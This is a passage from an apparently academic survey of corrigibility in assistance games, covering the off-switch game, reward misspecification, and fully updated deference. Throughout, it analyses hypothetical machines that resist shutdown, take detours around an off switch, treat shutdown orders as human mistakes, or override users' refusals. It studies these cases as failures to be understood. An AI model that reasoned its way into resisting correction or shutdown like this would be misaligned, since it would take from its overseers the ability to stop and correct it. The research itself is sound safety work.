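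Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, keep the prior and the human model and obtain a much stronger conclusion. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks remain. The first shape needs both at the side, while the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block at the side. A robot that thinks the person is building as if alone reasons that this is the only correct move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second. If its prior on the first shape was b, its posterior is 2b/(1 + b), and assuming a more rational person can't raise it further. With b below one third, the posterior stays under one half and the robot completes the second shape. The robot would also complete the second shape if the person had placed the block on top, so a person who wants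 the first shape has no way to get it.

The robot can resolve this by interpreting the move as a deliberate signal. The person works out how the robot would respond to each placement, and finds that the side is better for the first shape and the top is better for the second. A robot that expects this reasoning becomes certain of the right shape after one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal solution to every game where the person can signal each goal unambiguously and without losing reward. Their algorithm finds the solution in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions.

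The theorem assumes that both players know the prior, that the true goal is one of the candidates, and that the person is perfectly rational and signals on purpose. The last condition matters because the advantage of the right signal can be tiny, and only a perfectly rational person is sure to act on it. Somebody who wants the second shape and isn't thinking about signals will place the first block at the side half the time, and the robot will then confidently build towards the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to the worry that this kind of inference is more sensitive to errors in the human model. They argue that even if the model is inaccurate, the robot responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the outcome. That is a fair point if the person wants one of the two shapes and can learn which placement signals which shape. But if the person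 wants a third shape, either placement still makes the robot assign a probability of 1 to one of the two candidates, and Bayes' rule can't change that whatever the person does next.

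## When the person's real reward is missing from the machine's model

A small change to the hotel example removes the machine's reason to defer. Rob now believes that the booking's value to Alice is uniformly distributed between 20 and 60, but its true value to her is −30. He also expects her to give the wrong answer 10% of the time. He calculates that booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36, so he books, and Alice loses 30. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1 of the off-switch game, because Rob's model includes no bad bookings for Alice to stop.

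Suppose Rob did ask, but stayed free to ignore the answer, and Alice said no. Rob assigns a "no" the same 10% probability under every value he considers, because under each of them it would be a mistake. Bayes' rule therefore leaves his belief unchanged. If Alice refused ten times and her errors were independent, Rob's model would give this a probability of one in ten billion, and he would still expect the booking to be worth 40.

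### A sign error that orders can't correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies this problem in a series of small games. (CIRL is another name for assistance games, and an incorrigible machine is one that resists correction or shutdown.) The games adapt a model from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), in which a person gives orders and the machine decides each time whether to follow them. In the original model, the machine is given the person's reward function except for the parameter θ. Carey instead draws the machine's reward function at random in each game, so it can differ from the person's, but the machine's model leaves out that possibility.

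In the first game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the machine chooses between two actions. The safe action is worth 1 to the person. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. The machine has this formula right in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a sign error makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both numbers are above 1, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it has inferred about θ.

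The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. The person loses 50 in each of these, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. At best, the person gets 2 in the 50% of cases where θ = 0 and 1 in the remaining 45%. The expected value is therefore at most 1.45 − 2.5 = −1.05, so no human policy has a positive expected value.

Carey then adds an off switch to the risky path. The switch makes no difference as long as the machine decides whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0, and under the faulty machine's model continuing is always worth at least 2, so the machine treats a shutdown order as one of the person's rare mistakes.

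If the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, the person can come out ahead by ordering the safe action, then ordering a shutdown if the machine takes the risky path anyway. A working machine earns 1 and the switch stops a faulty one at 0, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But this depends on the machine passing through a state in which the person can use the switch, and in the next game the machine can go around that state. The faulty machine predicts that the person might order a shutdown, which it would have to obey, so it takes the detour and again causes the loss of 2.5.

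Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't solve this. A large enough reward stops the faulty machine, but it also stops the working one, and the game then has no value. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward equal to what the machine expected to get by continuing. In Carey's simple version, this works if the detour slightly lowers the machine's expected utility. If the detour slightly raises it, perhaps because the machine can reuse the switch's parts, the machine takes the detour. A finer adjustment could make it exactly indifferent to the detour as well, but then nothing determines what it does. With a rule to defer when indifferent, it would defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, which leaves little reason to give it any autonomy.

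### Why the earlier theorems don't help

Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible machine, which sometimes departs from the person's orders, does at least as well on average as one that follows them all. The proof assumes that the machine has the correct posterior over θ. A machine with a sign error interprets every order through the wrong reward function, so its posterior is wrong. More orders don't bring it closer to the truth.

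A grain of truth would fix the problem in the switch game, as it did for the coin. Suppose the faulty machine assigned a 1% probability to its sign being wrong, and assumed that the person chooses at random 1% of the time. The probability of a shutdown order would then be 0.5% if continuing were good and 99.5% if it were bad. After a single order, the machine would assign a probability of about 50% to continuing having a value of −50. Its estimate of the value of continuing would fall from about 27 to about −11, and it would shut down without being hard-coded to do so.

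Carey argues that designers can't count on this, because the machine would need the same kind of doubt about everything that could matter. A wrong prior causes the same trouble as a sign error, and a wrong discount rate can cause similar trouble. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will have to approximate it, and the approximations may contain mistakes too. A shutdown button is for cases where the other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on all of them being right.

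The games show that this failure is possible, but they don't measure how common it would be. If the loss from the bad outcome were less than 29 instead of 50, the first game would be worth playing even without a switch. Even so, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, cite the argument as the reason uncertainty about reward does not fully solve corrigibility, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats it for machines with a wrong prior over the person's values or rationality.

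### Missing features and extra features

A model that leaves out something people care about is harder to notice than a sign error, which a programmer would probably find sooner or later. Milli and colleagues simulated this omission with a reward that is a sum of an action's features, weighted by θ. Their standard set-up has ten features and ten possible actions in each round. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake. The machine estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores best.

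A machine with the right features follows most orders at first and gradually learns to override the bad ones, so it gains more reward for the person than a machine that always obeys. A machine with missing features obeys less than it would with the right model, and it can do worse than one that always obeys. A machine with irrelevant extra features obeys more than it would with the right model, but in the long run it still gains as much as possible.

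A machine that models the person's reward as a weighted sum of features can only follow an order that would be best under some set of weights. Suppose it sees two features, and three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both of the others. If the person orders it because of a third feature, the machine will treat the order as a mistake. Extra features give the machine more ways to explain the person's orders.

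Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of a richer model. This advice is good but limited, because the result about extra features assumes that the model also includes all the real ones. A model with many extra features could still lack one that the person's reward depends on.

They also propose a way to detect missing features. An estimate of the weights from a single order will favour the action the person ordered, if any weights can account for it. So the machine obeys for the first ten rounds and checks, for each order, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have picked the same action. If too many orders fail this check, the machine concludes that its features are inadequate and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this machine did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

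But the check works badly when the model is missing only a little. With ten actions and nine features that vary independently, each action is the best one under some weights. Every order therefore passes the check, and the machine never detects the missing tenth feature. Carey gives another case, where the error is in a different part of the machine's model. The machine can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the machine calculates that it predicts the person perfectly, and after the trial period it performs the bad one every time. If the good action is shutting down, the machine will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

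### Apparent irrationality as a warning

Rob should have inferred from ten refusals in a row that something was wrong, because they were improbable under every hypothesis he had. The robot in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of signal. If a person seems irrational under every reward function the robot considers, its class of reward functions is probably too small.

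The robot is an arm with seven joints that carries a cup, and people correct it by pushing it. Suppose somebody pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to change the cup's height above the table, which the robot does have a feature for. An ordinary learning method infers that the person wants the cup at a different height.

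Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot compare the push with the easiest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If u is the actual push and u* the easiest one, the robot estimates the person's rationality as

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, here 7, and a higher β̂ means a more rational person. Suppose somebody pushes with a force of 5 units. If 4.9 would have been enough, β̂ is about 3.5. If 3 would have been enough, it is about 0.2, and the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push concerned a feature it knows, and the lower this probability is, the less it changes its weights.

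The conversion needs examples of both kinds of push. The researchers asked 12 people to correct a particular feature and calculated what β̂ would have been for robots whose models did or didn't include that feature. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included it (p = 0.0017). This calibration assumes that pushes about a future missing feature will look like the ones in the sample.

Another 12 people tried the method on a working robot. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's model included the relevant feature in one task of each pair. Everyone used both the new method and an ordinary one that learned from every push, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The researchers measured how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the ideal path. The new method's error was significantly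 lower when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but the methods' errors didn't detectably differ when the model included it (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), though they didn't think it completed the tasks or understood them better.

The last result makes sense because the method only stops the robot from drawing the wrong conclusion about what the person wants. The robot doesn't learn the right one, so it carries on with its old objective. That is acceptable when the person can push the arm again, but it would be the wrong response to a shutdown order. In the off-switch game, the machine has reason to override a person whose choices look random. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, the robot obeys when its detector gives a similar warning. A designer who adds a detector therefore also has to decide in advance what the machine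 should do when the detector is triggered.

A robot can also fail to detect that its model is missing the person's real reward. In a follow-up study, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had 12 people guide the arm through whole movements. The robot kept a joint belief about the reward and the person's rationality, and its reward model included the distance to a laptop but not the distance to the person. When the task was to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right reward. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, it correctly had low confidence in every reward it considered. But with a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and from those the robot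 confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop.

The reverse error also occurred, with demonstrations looking noisy even though the feature was in the class. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the reward clearly. People can look irrational because the machine's model of how they act is wrong, and the detector alone can't always distinguish this from a missing reward.

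Bobu and colleagues expect false confidence to be more common in larger classes of reward functions, because a larger class is more likely to contain one that fits the person's behavior fairly well. This complicates the advice to use a richer model. Extra features make the machine more obedient and omissions less likely, but they also make the remaining omissions harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues propose collecting much more varied human input, until no single hypothesis can explain all of it.

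### Asking about neglected features

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot ask questions. It starts with a person showing a robot how to carry coffee past a laptop. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at varying distances, so the robot can't tell whether the distance doesn't matter or the person wasn't attending to it. In the paper's model, the probability of a path depends on each feature's weight multiplied by the attention the person gave that feature. If the attention was zero, every weight fits the data equally well, so the feature's weight isn't identifiable.

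Their robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations by people who do or don't attend to that feature. It then tells people which features they seem to have neglected and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. When it learns from the combined data, it gives each feature more weight in the demonstrations where the person was attending to it.

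Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Their demonstrations raised a normalised reward score by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed them what it had learned. Most of the gain came from the weighting, without which the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. Because the robot always named the right feature, the study tested the effect of its question but not its ability to detect which feature was neglected. Simulations tested the detector, which did better than random questions by varying amounts.

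Merker and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) makes the same assumption and uses the same kind of detection to choose which preferences to ask people about. Both methods deal with features that are on the list but that the person hasn't taught properly. If a feature isn't on the list, the robot can't measure its variation or ask about it.

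Language models can suggest features that a programmer would miss, but they can also remove features. In one of the simulations, Merker and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to filter the list, telling it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect trouble from ignoring it and to drop doubtful cases. This saves people from pointless questions about the fork and the apple on the table, but a user with an unusual concern might never be asked about it.

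### An override that doesn't depend on the reward model

Carey suggests making shutdown depend on as little as possible. A small module, simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously, would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else. The rest of the machine must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module and some small incentive to keep it, even if the prior, reward function or list of actions is wrong. The game with the detour shows that the module alone isn't enough. Carey thought such a machine was feasible within the framework of assistance games but did not construct one.

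*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an existing goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept updates. This addresses whether the machine shuts down when someone asks. The original goal must still ensure that the person knows enough to ask at the right time and that the shutdown itself does no harm.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly. The machine maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅:

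- U₁ is 1 if the machine waits for the person's approval, and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
- U₂ penalises changes in the expected availability of a working off switch.
- U₃ is 1 if everything the machine tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
- U₄ penalises side effects, measured by how much an action changes the prospects for a set of other goals.
- U₅ is the reward for the task itself, which always lies between −B and B.

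The proof for a single round compares a machine that sometimes acts without approval with a copy that waits instead. Waiting raises U₁ by 2. In the worst case it lowers U₃ by 2, U₄ by 1 and U₅ by 2B. So waiting is better whenever 2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, and the designer chooses weights that satisfy this. If B is 60 and α₅ is 1, Nayebi's conditions together require α₁ to be above 240. Rob expects to lose 4 units by asking Alice, which is too little to outweigh the gain in U₁ at that weight, so he asks.

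The argument doesn't use the machine's beliefs about what the person wants, so it still holds when the reward class leaves out the person's true reward. The drawback is that the machine seeks approval for everything and loses the advantage over plain obedience that Milli and colleagues measured.

The model does have to be correct about other things, including what the machine's actions lead to and in which states the off switch works. If it confuses acting with waiting, as the model of Carey's machine confused two actions, the machine will receive the reward for deference while acting on its own. The machine also needs a reliable test of whether its own statements are true. If it learns the utilities from data, the bound on its failures depends on the largest error, across all possible histories, in the utilities' weighted sum. Nayebi's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but a small average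 error would not satisfy the theorem, because the error could still be large in a rare situation.

The theorem for many rounds has a stricter condition. Waiting now could reduce rewards in later rounds, so each safety margin must exceed the largest possible loss of those rewards. Nayebi notes that larger weights can't achieve this if the discount factor γ is one half or more, and suggests clipping the rewards. The condition on side effects is stricter still, because its margin is less than α₄, while the possible later loss is 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights that is more than 4α₄. So γ must be below 1/9, which means a reward in the next round must count for less than a ninth of a reward now.

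A machine can meet all of the single-round criteria for corrigibility without benefiting the person. In Nayebi's example, the proposed action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything, so the person loses 2. To guarantee a benefit in a single round, Nayebi assumes that the person refuses whenever the evidence available to them makes shutdown the better choice, and that shutting down is not harmful on average. Over many rounds, the guarantee also requires the expected task reward to be at least B on every history without a safety failure. Since B is the maximum task reward, the machine must earn the maximum on every such history, and the formula then allows no error in the learned utilities or the planning.

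## Whether uncertainty about reward keeps a machine deferential

In the off-switch game, a machine lets a person switch it off because it doesn't know what the person wants, but a good assistant is supposed to find that out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, as a corollary to their first theorem, that if the machine is certain what an action is worth, deferring to the person is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational, and even then the machine gains nothing by deferring. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model the person as boundedly rational and also find that a machine must be uncertain about the person's utility to leave its off switch alone.

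This suggests that deference will fade as the machine learns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that it may disappear much earlier, once the machine expects to learn. His argument is called the problem of fully updated deference, where "fully updated" means that the machine has learned everything about its goal that it can reasonably find out.

### Three candidate utility functions

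Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a machine that assigns a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. A utility function here plays the role of the reward function in an assistance game. No single outcome is nearly optimal for all three. The machine also believes that people's behaviour depends on which function is right. For example, it believes that if U₂ is right, people left to themselves will produce outcomes that score fairly well on U₂.

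The machine begins to optimise U₁, then sees its programmers walking towards the off switch. It concludes that U₁ is wrong and now gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. At this point it has five options:

- π₁: carry on optimising U₁
- π₂: switch to U₂
- π₃: switch to U₃
- π₄: optimise the average of U₂ and U₃
- π₅: shut down and let people pursue whatever they value

Let m be the outcome the machine would reach under π₄, and let v₂ and v₃ be the outcomes people would reach after a shutdown if U₂ or U₃ were right. The machine prefers to shut down when

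½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

Suppose each function runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best the machine could do if it optimised that function alone. The compromise m scores 0.5 on both functions, and guessing between them is no better on average. If people would score 0.6 on whichever function is right, the machine shuts down because they know which one that is, even though it is a much better optimiser than they are.

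The inequality can also fail. If U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, a universe with half of each scores well on the average of the two, and nothing people are likely to do would score better. The machine defers only if the candidate functions conflict and people do reasonably well on the correct one. The first condition is easier to meet with more candidates. If a thousand equally likely functions compete for the same resources, a compromise scores about 0.001 on each, so people only have to score higher than that on the correct function.

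### The sixth option

Arbital then adds π₆, in which the machine avoids being shut down, gathers as much evidence as possible about which function is right, and optimises the result. If the machine expects to identify the right function nine times in ten and scores nothing otherwise, π₆ is worth 0.9, compared with 0.6 for shutting down. π₅ would score higher only if people were better at satisfying the right function than a machine that had studied them for as long as it found useful.

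The machine can now learn without asking, as Rob could when he was able to read Alice's messages. It was willing to defer to people because it believed their behaviour fits the right reward function. If that belief is correct, it can learn the function by watching them.

Making the machine believe that it can't learn any more probably wouldn't keep it deferential. If its beliefs don't connect people's behaviour to the right reward function, it can't learn from people, but it also has no reason to leave the decision to them. If people's behaviour is instead uninformative because it scores well on every remaining candidate reward function, the machine can probably find something that scores even better on all of them.

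The machine may still have uncertainty that no observation would reduce. It then acts on the average of the remaining reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about ordinary decision problems, where an agent that can't learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if the expected reward were the true one. Arbital uses T for the function that remains after all the updating. Since T is fixed, a fully updated machine has the usual reason to stop anyone from changing its goal.

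The machine doesn't yet know which function T will be, but it can predict that it will later be well placed to optimise T if it is still running. So it resists shutdown even while it is uncertain, and for the same reason it resists any attempt to rewrite its learning rule. It may well be careful in other ways before it has finished learning, such as by asking questions and avoiding irreversible steps.

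Neth casts some doubt on the premise that the machine will choose to learn. An agent can rationally refuse free information if it gives extra weight to the worst case, lacks precise probabilities, or isn't certain it will update by Bayes' rule. A real machine should have some doubt about its updating, because exact updating is so hard to compute. But these results are little help to a designer, since a machine that avoids information about people's preferences has less reason to ask them anything.

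### Where the updating ends

Let V be what people really value, treated for simplicity as a utility function. Whether the machine's resistance does any harm depends on how far T is from V.

If the machine's prior has a grain of truth for V, its human model is correct, and the evidence is enough to single V out, then T equals V. The machine still resists shutdown, but only when staying on serves V better. Arbital accepts this, and says that a prior known to lead reliably to V would reduce the whole problem to building a machine with that prior. An off switch would still have some use, because people might know facts about the world that the machine doesn't. Garber and colleagues find that when the person and the machine each know facts the other doesn't, the machine sometimes avoids shutdown even if the person it assists is perfectly rational.

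If V isn't in the class, T is some other function, and the machine resists correction exactly when people have noticed that something is wrong. Carey's sign-error counterexamples are small cases of this. Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes another, in which a machine wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. People try to switch it off, and point out that if it goes ahead now it will never be sure it got the colour right. The machine asks them their favourite colour. They tell it red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about people's preferences and wanted to learn them, but every hypothesis it had was about paperclips.

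T can also differ from V when V is in the class but isn't identifiable. The machine then optimises an average of the functions that fit the evidence, weighted by its prior.

Researchers turned to uncertainty about reward because nobody could write down the right reward function. Neth points out that if deference depends on the prior, somebody has to write down the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether they have one at all. An assistance game includes only the first kind.

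### Russell's answers

Alexander put the argument to Stuart Russell and published Russell's exchange with Yudkowsky. Russell objects that an assistance-game machine starts from a weak prior and converges gradually, so it will act cautiously and ask permission as long as it can learn more. He says the machine in MIRI's example is certain of a terrible utility function, which could only happen if its designers had given every other function a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answers that the problem can arise without certainty. The machine stops learning when the benefit of more information no longer outweighs the downside of getting it, and then maximises the mean of the remaining utility functions. He expects that mean to be very far from human values under any learning rule anybody can currently state.

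Russell also denies that an imperfect prior must be fatal. If the prior excludes the true function but includes one that is 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve alone. This is nearly right if "0.1% different" means that the two functions are close on every outcome. Let U′ be the machine's function, u′ its best outcome and v the best outcome under V. If U′ and V never differ by more than ε, then

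V(u′) ≥ U′(u′) − ε ≥ U′(v) − ε ≥ V(v) − 2ε

If ε is 0.1% of the best attainable value, people keep at least 99.8% of that value. But the two functions can also agree on 999 outcomes in a thousand while U′ gives its highest score to a disaster. A machine that optimises U′ will then choose the disaster, and the bound doesn't apply because the error isn't small everywhere. The errors in Carey's games are of this kind, and so are missing features.

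In another answer, Russell applies the off-switch game to the sixth option itself, with "do nothing and keep observing" as the proposed action. Unless the machine is already certain how people would respond, it should announce this action and give them the chance to switch it off. Russell asks what the issue is if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

However, the guarantee comes from the machine's own model. As the hotel example showed, a machine that is nearly sure an action is good will ask only a very reliable person. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.1% to the possibility that staying on would be harmful, and the harm would be as large as the benefit if staying on were good. Then it won't ask anyone who gives the wrong answer more than once in a thousand times. Whether 0.1% is a reasonable figure again depends on the prior.

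Alexander concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's answers work if that can't happen, and Yudkowsky's work if it can.

### Who may set misspecification aside?

Defenders of reward uncertainty can accept all this and still argue that updated deference reduces to two other problems. One is finding a good prior, and the other is that developers may prefer machines that act effectively over machines with well-calibrated beliefs. They all agree that the prior must give V some probability. So suppose that V is U₁, U₂ or U₃, and the machine refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than people would by whichever function is right. If it is correct, shutting it down would have been a mistake by people's own values. Similarly, a toddler is better off when parents don't do everything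 it demands in anger. If the machine is incorrect, it has made an error of fact, and more capable machines should make fewer of those.

This diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection. Many alignment researchers want a machine that accepts correction so that they don't have to solve value learning first. They expect the prior to be wrong, or the available evidence to leave human values underdetermined. Reward uncertainty doesn't help them if it produces acceptable behaviour only once value learning is solved. Researchers can reasonably set misspecification aside and study what follows if they think a good enough prior is achievable, but not if they want an off switch as insurance against a bad one. Greater capability won't repair the prior either, because a machine that reasons perfectly from the wrong hypothesis class will find no error in its reasoning.

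One of two more hopeful replies is that the limit may be a long way off. A machine that will have a billion years to use what it learns loses only a millionth of that time by studying people for another thousand years. The extra study is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a one-in-a-million chance that it would reveal a fact that doubles the value of everything afterwards. A well-specified assistant would be very patient, and in the meantime people could improve their models of human values. But the machine estimates the value of further study from its own hypotheses. The paperclip machine would study colour preferences for as long as it judged that worthwhile, and never investigate whether anybody wants paperclips.

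The other reply is that a Bayesian never stops being correctable, because enough contrary evidence can always reverse its beliefs. It also can't predict which way its next update will go, or it would have updated already. Both statements are true of hypotheses inside the class (though a machine can still predict that it will become more certain). A further part of the reply is that a sensible reasoner who sees a one-in-a-billion event will suspect that it has left something out and will invent new hypotheses. A person would do this, and a machine that did it would be worth building, but Bayes' rule doesn't invent hypotheses. Rob's belief about the hotel, for example, was the same after ten refusals to which his model had assigned almost no probability.

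### Doubt that survives learning

According to Arbital, a machine that keeps deferring when people head for the off switch would have to infer that its whole way of learning about values leads to the wrong answer, and that this will remain true even after it takes the inference into account. A machine with ordinary uncertainty instead updates its beliefs when it sees people approaching the switch, then trusts the updated beliefs. Arbital's closest comparison is Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a reliable predictor has told you that whichever of two cities you choose, you will turn out to have chosen wrongly. Arbital presents this kind of reasoning as a research direction and doesn't construct a machine that uses it.

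*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the same requirement from an engineer's side. The machine must keep its understanding that it may be flawed as it learns about the world and repairs its own thinking. The post compares this to a person who follows moral rules even when their own calculations favour an exception, which is stable only if they never fully trust those calculations. A toy prior that never updates on certain abstract beliefs is easy to write down, but the post says it would be "an impressive achievement" to build the same property into a general-purpose reasoner that has to become confident about most other things.

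Other designs don't rely on uncertainty about the objective. *The Veto Variable* mentions Elliott Thornley's proposal, which relies instead on giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between a longer and a shorter run.

### More rounds, mistakes and the cost of asking

The argument about full updating concerns a very capable machine with a long time to learn. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that deference can fail under much more ordinary conditions. The post starts from the off-switch game and relaxes the assumptions that the game has one round, the person is rational and feedback is free.

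Its example of a longer game has 100 rounds and two possible actions for the robot. Suppose Rob books Alice's room on 100 trips and there are two hotels. He proposes the first, and Alice tells him to shut down. He correctly infers that the first hotel is worth less than nothing to her. But he has learned nothing about the second, so his belief about it is the same as in the earlier hotel example. If he stays on and proposes it, he can expect 18 per trip, or 1,782 over the remaining 99. Shutting down is worth 0. So Rob books nothing on the first trip, then ignores the order and proposes the second hotel. He does this even though Alice is perfectly rational and nothing is missing from his model of her preferences.

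The post repairs this by giving Alice a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves Rob running. A rational Alice would say "wait" if the second hotel were worth having, so if she orders him to shut down instead, Rob can infer that neither hotel is worth having and that he has nothing to gain by disobeying. This requires Alice to know what every later proposal would be worth. If there were a third hotel that she had never heard of, Rob would again have a reason to keep running.

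The longer game also makes mistakes more likely, because Alice may have to judge plans that cover many rounds and depend on her later answers. If Rob knows that she wrongly orders a shutdown 10% of the time, he will sometimes ignore her. Telling him that she is never wrong would restore his obedience, but if she then approved a harmful plan by mistake, he would conclude that she liked the consequences. The post suggests that she approve only plans in which Rob checks with her before each small action. A commenter doubts that small actions are always easy to judge, citing the individual bits a machine sends over the internet.

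The third assumption matters when a machine checks often. The hotel examples in which Rob expected to gain 8 or 0.5 by asking Alice ignored the value of her time. If each question takes attention worth 1 unit, he still asks in the first case but books without asking in the second. Most people would want him to, since an assistant that asks permission before it picks up each mug is useless, but by the standard of the off-switch game he has stopped deferring.

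The post describes its machines' failures as somewhat reassuring, because when the machines fail they tend to pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out a proposal that a person has just rejected. It suggests treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. The commenter isn't convinced that slightly modified assistance games are nearly corrigible, because they let people correct the machine's beliefs about its objective but not the rules by which it forms those beliefs.

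The same commenter thinks the post blames the wrong assumption. An irrational person does little harm if the machine knows exactly how they are irrational and its prior covers their values. The damage comes when either of these is wrong. The hotel figures support this. In the version where Rob's belief ranges from −10 to 90, suppose Alice answers wrongly 10% of the time and Rob knows it. Asking her is worth 36.4 and booking without asking is worth 40, so he stops deferring to her and books. If his beliefs are right, this leaves her better off by 3.6 on average. It becomes bad for her if Rob overestimates how often she is wrong, or if his prior leaves out the chance that she would hate the hotel. Another contributor to the discussion imagines a machine that is convinced somebody loves vanilla ice cream. When they ask for chocolate, it concludes that they have a bias against admitting their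 plain tastes.

The post's author agrees that a wrong model of humans is a severe problem, and says eliminating the error seems impossible unless researchers can fully simulate human minds. The author would rather build systems that tolerate a wrong model, perhaps by keeping several models of how people choose, or by giving up the Bayesian approach that requires one.

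## When the machine is wrong about how people choose

Rob learns Alice's preferences from her actions, so he relies on his model of how she chooses. In the off-switch game, a wrong model could make him defer too much or too little. It can also make him learn the wrong reward function, even when the right one is in the class he considers and no features are missing.

### Three standard models

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning uses one of three models of human behavior. Two of them rely on Q*(s, a), the total reward a person can expect if they take action a in state s and act optimally from then on.

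- Under *optimality*, the person always takes an action with the highest Q*.
- Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability of action a in state s is exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, b)), where the sum runs over all the available actions b.
- Under *maximum causal entropy*, the person's policy π maximises E[Σ γᵗ(R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)))], where H is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

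A person with a higher β chooses the better option more reliably. If one hotel is worth one unit more to Alice than another, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% when β is 3. A Boltzmann-rational person plans as if they would make no mistakes later. In the third model, the person gets a bonus, weighted by α, for being unpredictable, and so tends to prefer situations that leave many acceptable options open.

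All three models are much simpler than people. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that human data differ observably from data simulated with these models.

### Why choices alone don't reveal preferences

Instead of assuming a human model, a machine could try to learn one from behaviour, together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone isn't enough for this. Suppose Alice always books the cheaper of two hotels. Two explanations fit:

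- She prefers the cheap hotel and picks what she likes best.
- She prefers the expensive hotel and picks what she likes least.

Both explanations give probability 1 to every booking she makes, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. This is a failure of identifiability, and Rob won't find the true explanation even if it is in his class with plenty of prior weight (a "grain of truth").

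Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner* that turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, so if (p, R) explains a person's behaviour, (−p, −R) explains it too. In fact, every reward function fits every policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

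More observation doesn't help either, because the result already assumes that the machine knows what the person would do in every state, including how they would answer questions about their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that the person's behaviour can't rule out. Regret here is measured against the best policy for that function.

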